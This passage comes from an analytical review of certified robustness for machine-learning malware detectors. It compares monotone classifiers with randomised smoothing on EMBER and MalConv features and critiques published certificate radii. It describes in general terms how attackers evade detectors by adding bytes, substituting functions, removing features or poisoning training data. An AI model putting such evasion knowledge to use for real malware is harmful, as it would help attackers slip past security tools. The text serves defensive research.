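An attacker can lower some features by adding material to a file. If 300 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a particular value, that value's entry in the byte histogram is 0.30. Adding 1,000 bytes with other values lowers the entry to 0.15, and a monotone classifier may then give the file a lower score.

Gimenez and colleagues found that monotonicity gave no protection on EMBER's features for this reason. Of 200 detected malware files, 73.5% stayed detected under all eight attacks on monotone boosted trees, compared with 75.0% on ordinary ones. With 40 features chosen to be hard to lower, the monotone trees still detected every file. But their AUC, which measures how well the scores separate malware from benign files across all thresholds, was only 76.2%. Ordinary trees on the same 40 features had an AUC of 92.3% and still detected 99.0% of the files.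 The choice of features therefore provided most of the measured protection, although only the monotone trees had a guarantee.

A single overlooked feature can invalidate the proof. Fleshman and colleagues put non-negative weights in every layer of MalConv, which reads a fixed number of bytes and pads shorter files to that length. The network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, probably because the malware in its training data tended to be smaller. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score, so the attack's success rate fell from 95.4% to 0.6% rather than to zero.

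Replacing one system function with an equivalent lowers one feature while raising another. To handle such substitutions, Gimenez and colleagues designed a network that learns combinations of features, such as the total for both functions, that known attacks cannot lower. On EMBER's features, the network still detected 96.0% of the malware under attack, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. It protects only against the kinds of change in its training examples.

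Removing malicious features is the most obvious way around a monotone classifier. Herzog and colleagues don't test such attacks, and they describe removing these features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Removing any string, even a benign one, can lower the score if that string supplied one of the 200 maxima, so the proof doesn't establish their claim that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features.

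The proof also assumes a fixed model. An attacker who can influence the training data may cause the next version to give the same malware a lower score, even if that version is still monotone. Incer and colleagues exclude such poisoning from their analysis. Herzog and colleagues suggest that benign apps containing malicious-looking features could poison MalSets, which matters for a detector that learns from new apps every month.

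### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a feature vector, provides a different guarantee. It allows features to move in both directions but limits the size of the change. Suppose every feature receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ*, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, more than half, have the majority label. No perturbation with an L2 length below

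*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can then change the majority. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share *p* of the distribution below it. It is 0 when *p* is one half and grows as the vote becomes more one-sided.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to EMBER's 2,381 features in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*. Their detector classifies 50 altered copies of each file. Because this gives only an estimate of *p*, the detector uses the lower limit of a 99.9% Wilson interval. In their example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malware and *σ* is 0.3. They calculate a lower limit of about 0.78 and a radius of about 0.23. With the same *σ* and 50 copies, the radius is at most about 0.3, even if every copy is classified as malware.

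The formula relies on a theorem that requires noise on every feature, but the method that Giri and colleagues describe sets some groups of features to zero and adds noise to only a tenth of the remaining features. Suppose the underlying classifier labels a file malware when one feature exceeds 0.5, and the file's value is 0.51. If the method zeroes a tenth of the groups, that feature keeps its exact value in 81% of the copies. The classifier labels about 86% of the copies malware, which gives a radius of roughly 0.1. But lowering the feature by 0.02 puts it below the cut-off in the 81% of copies where it is unaltered, and the majority switches to benign. The published radii are therefore not valid certificates for this method.

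The radii would be very small even with the right noise. Giri and colleagues describe how they prepared the features but don't mention rescaling them. If they used raw values, adding a single byte would change the file size by 1, which exceeds a radius of 0.3, so a certificate of that size would cover almost no real change to a program.

Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on unmodified files, which was 99.81% for the smoothed model and 99.75% for the ordinary one. When random noise affected 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed model detected 99.6% of the malware and the ordinary one 87.0%. But random noise is much weaker than an attack in a chosen direction. Giri and colleagues also tested real programs with automatically rewritten code, but the ordinary model already detected 99.80% of them, so smoothing could improve detection very little.

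The table sets out what each guarantee covers when its assumptions hold.

| | Monotone classifier | Smoothing with Gaussian noise on every feature |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Any that lower no feature, without a size limit | Any with an L2 length below *R*, in either direction |
| Label that cannot change | "Malware", for files already detected | The majority label, whether "malware" or "benign" |
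| Certainty | Complete, for a fixed model | Limited by the confidence level of the vote estimate |
| Main gap | Removals, and additions that lower a feature | Larger changes, however harmless they are to the malware |

Neither guarantee ensures that the original label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a detector can certify a file that an attacker has already altered. If the altered malware is far enough inside the benign region, smoothing will certify it as benign. A monotone classifier never certifies that label, but its guarantee doesn't cover malware that it missed from the start.
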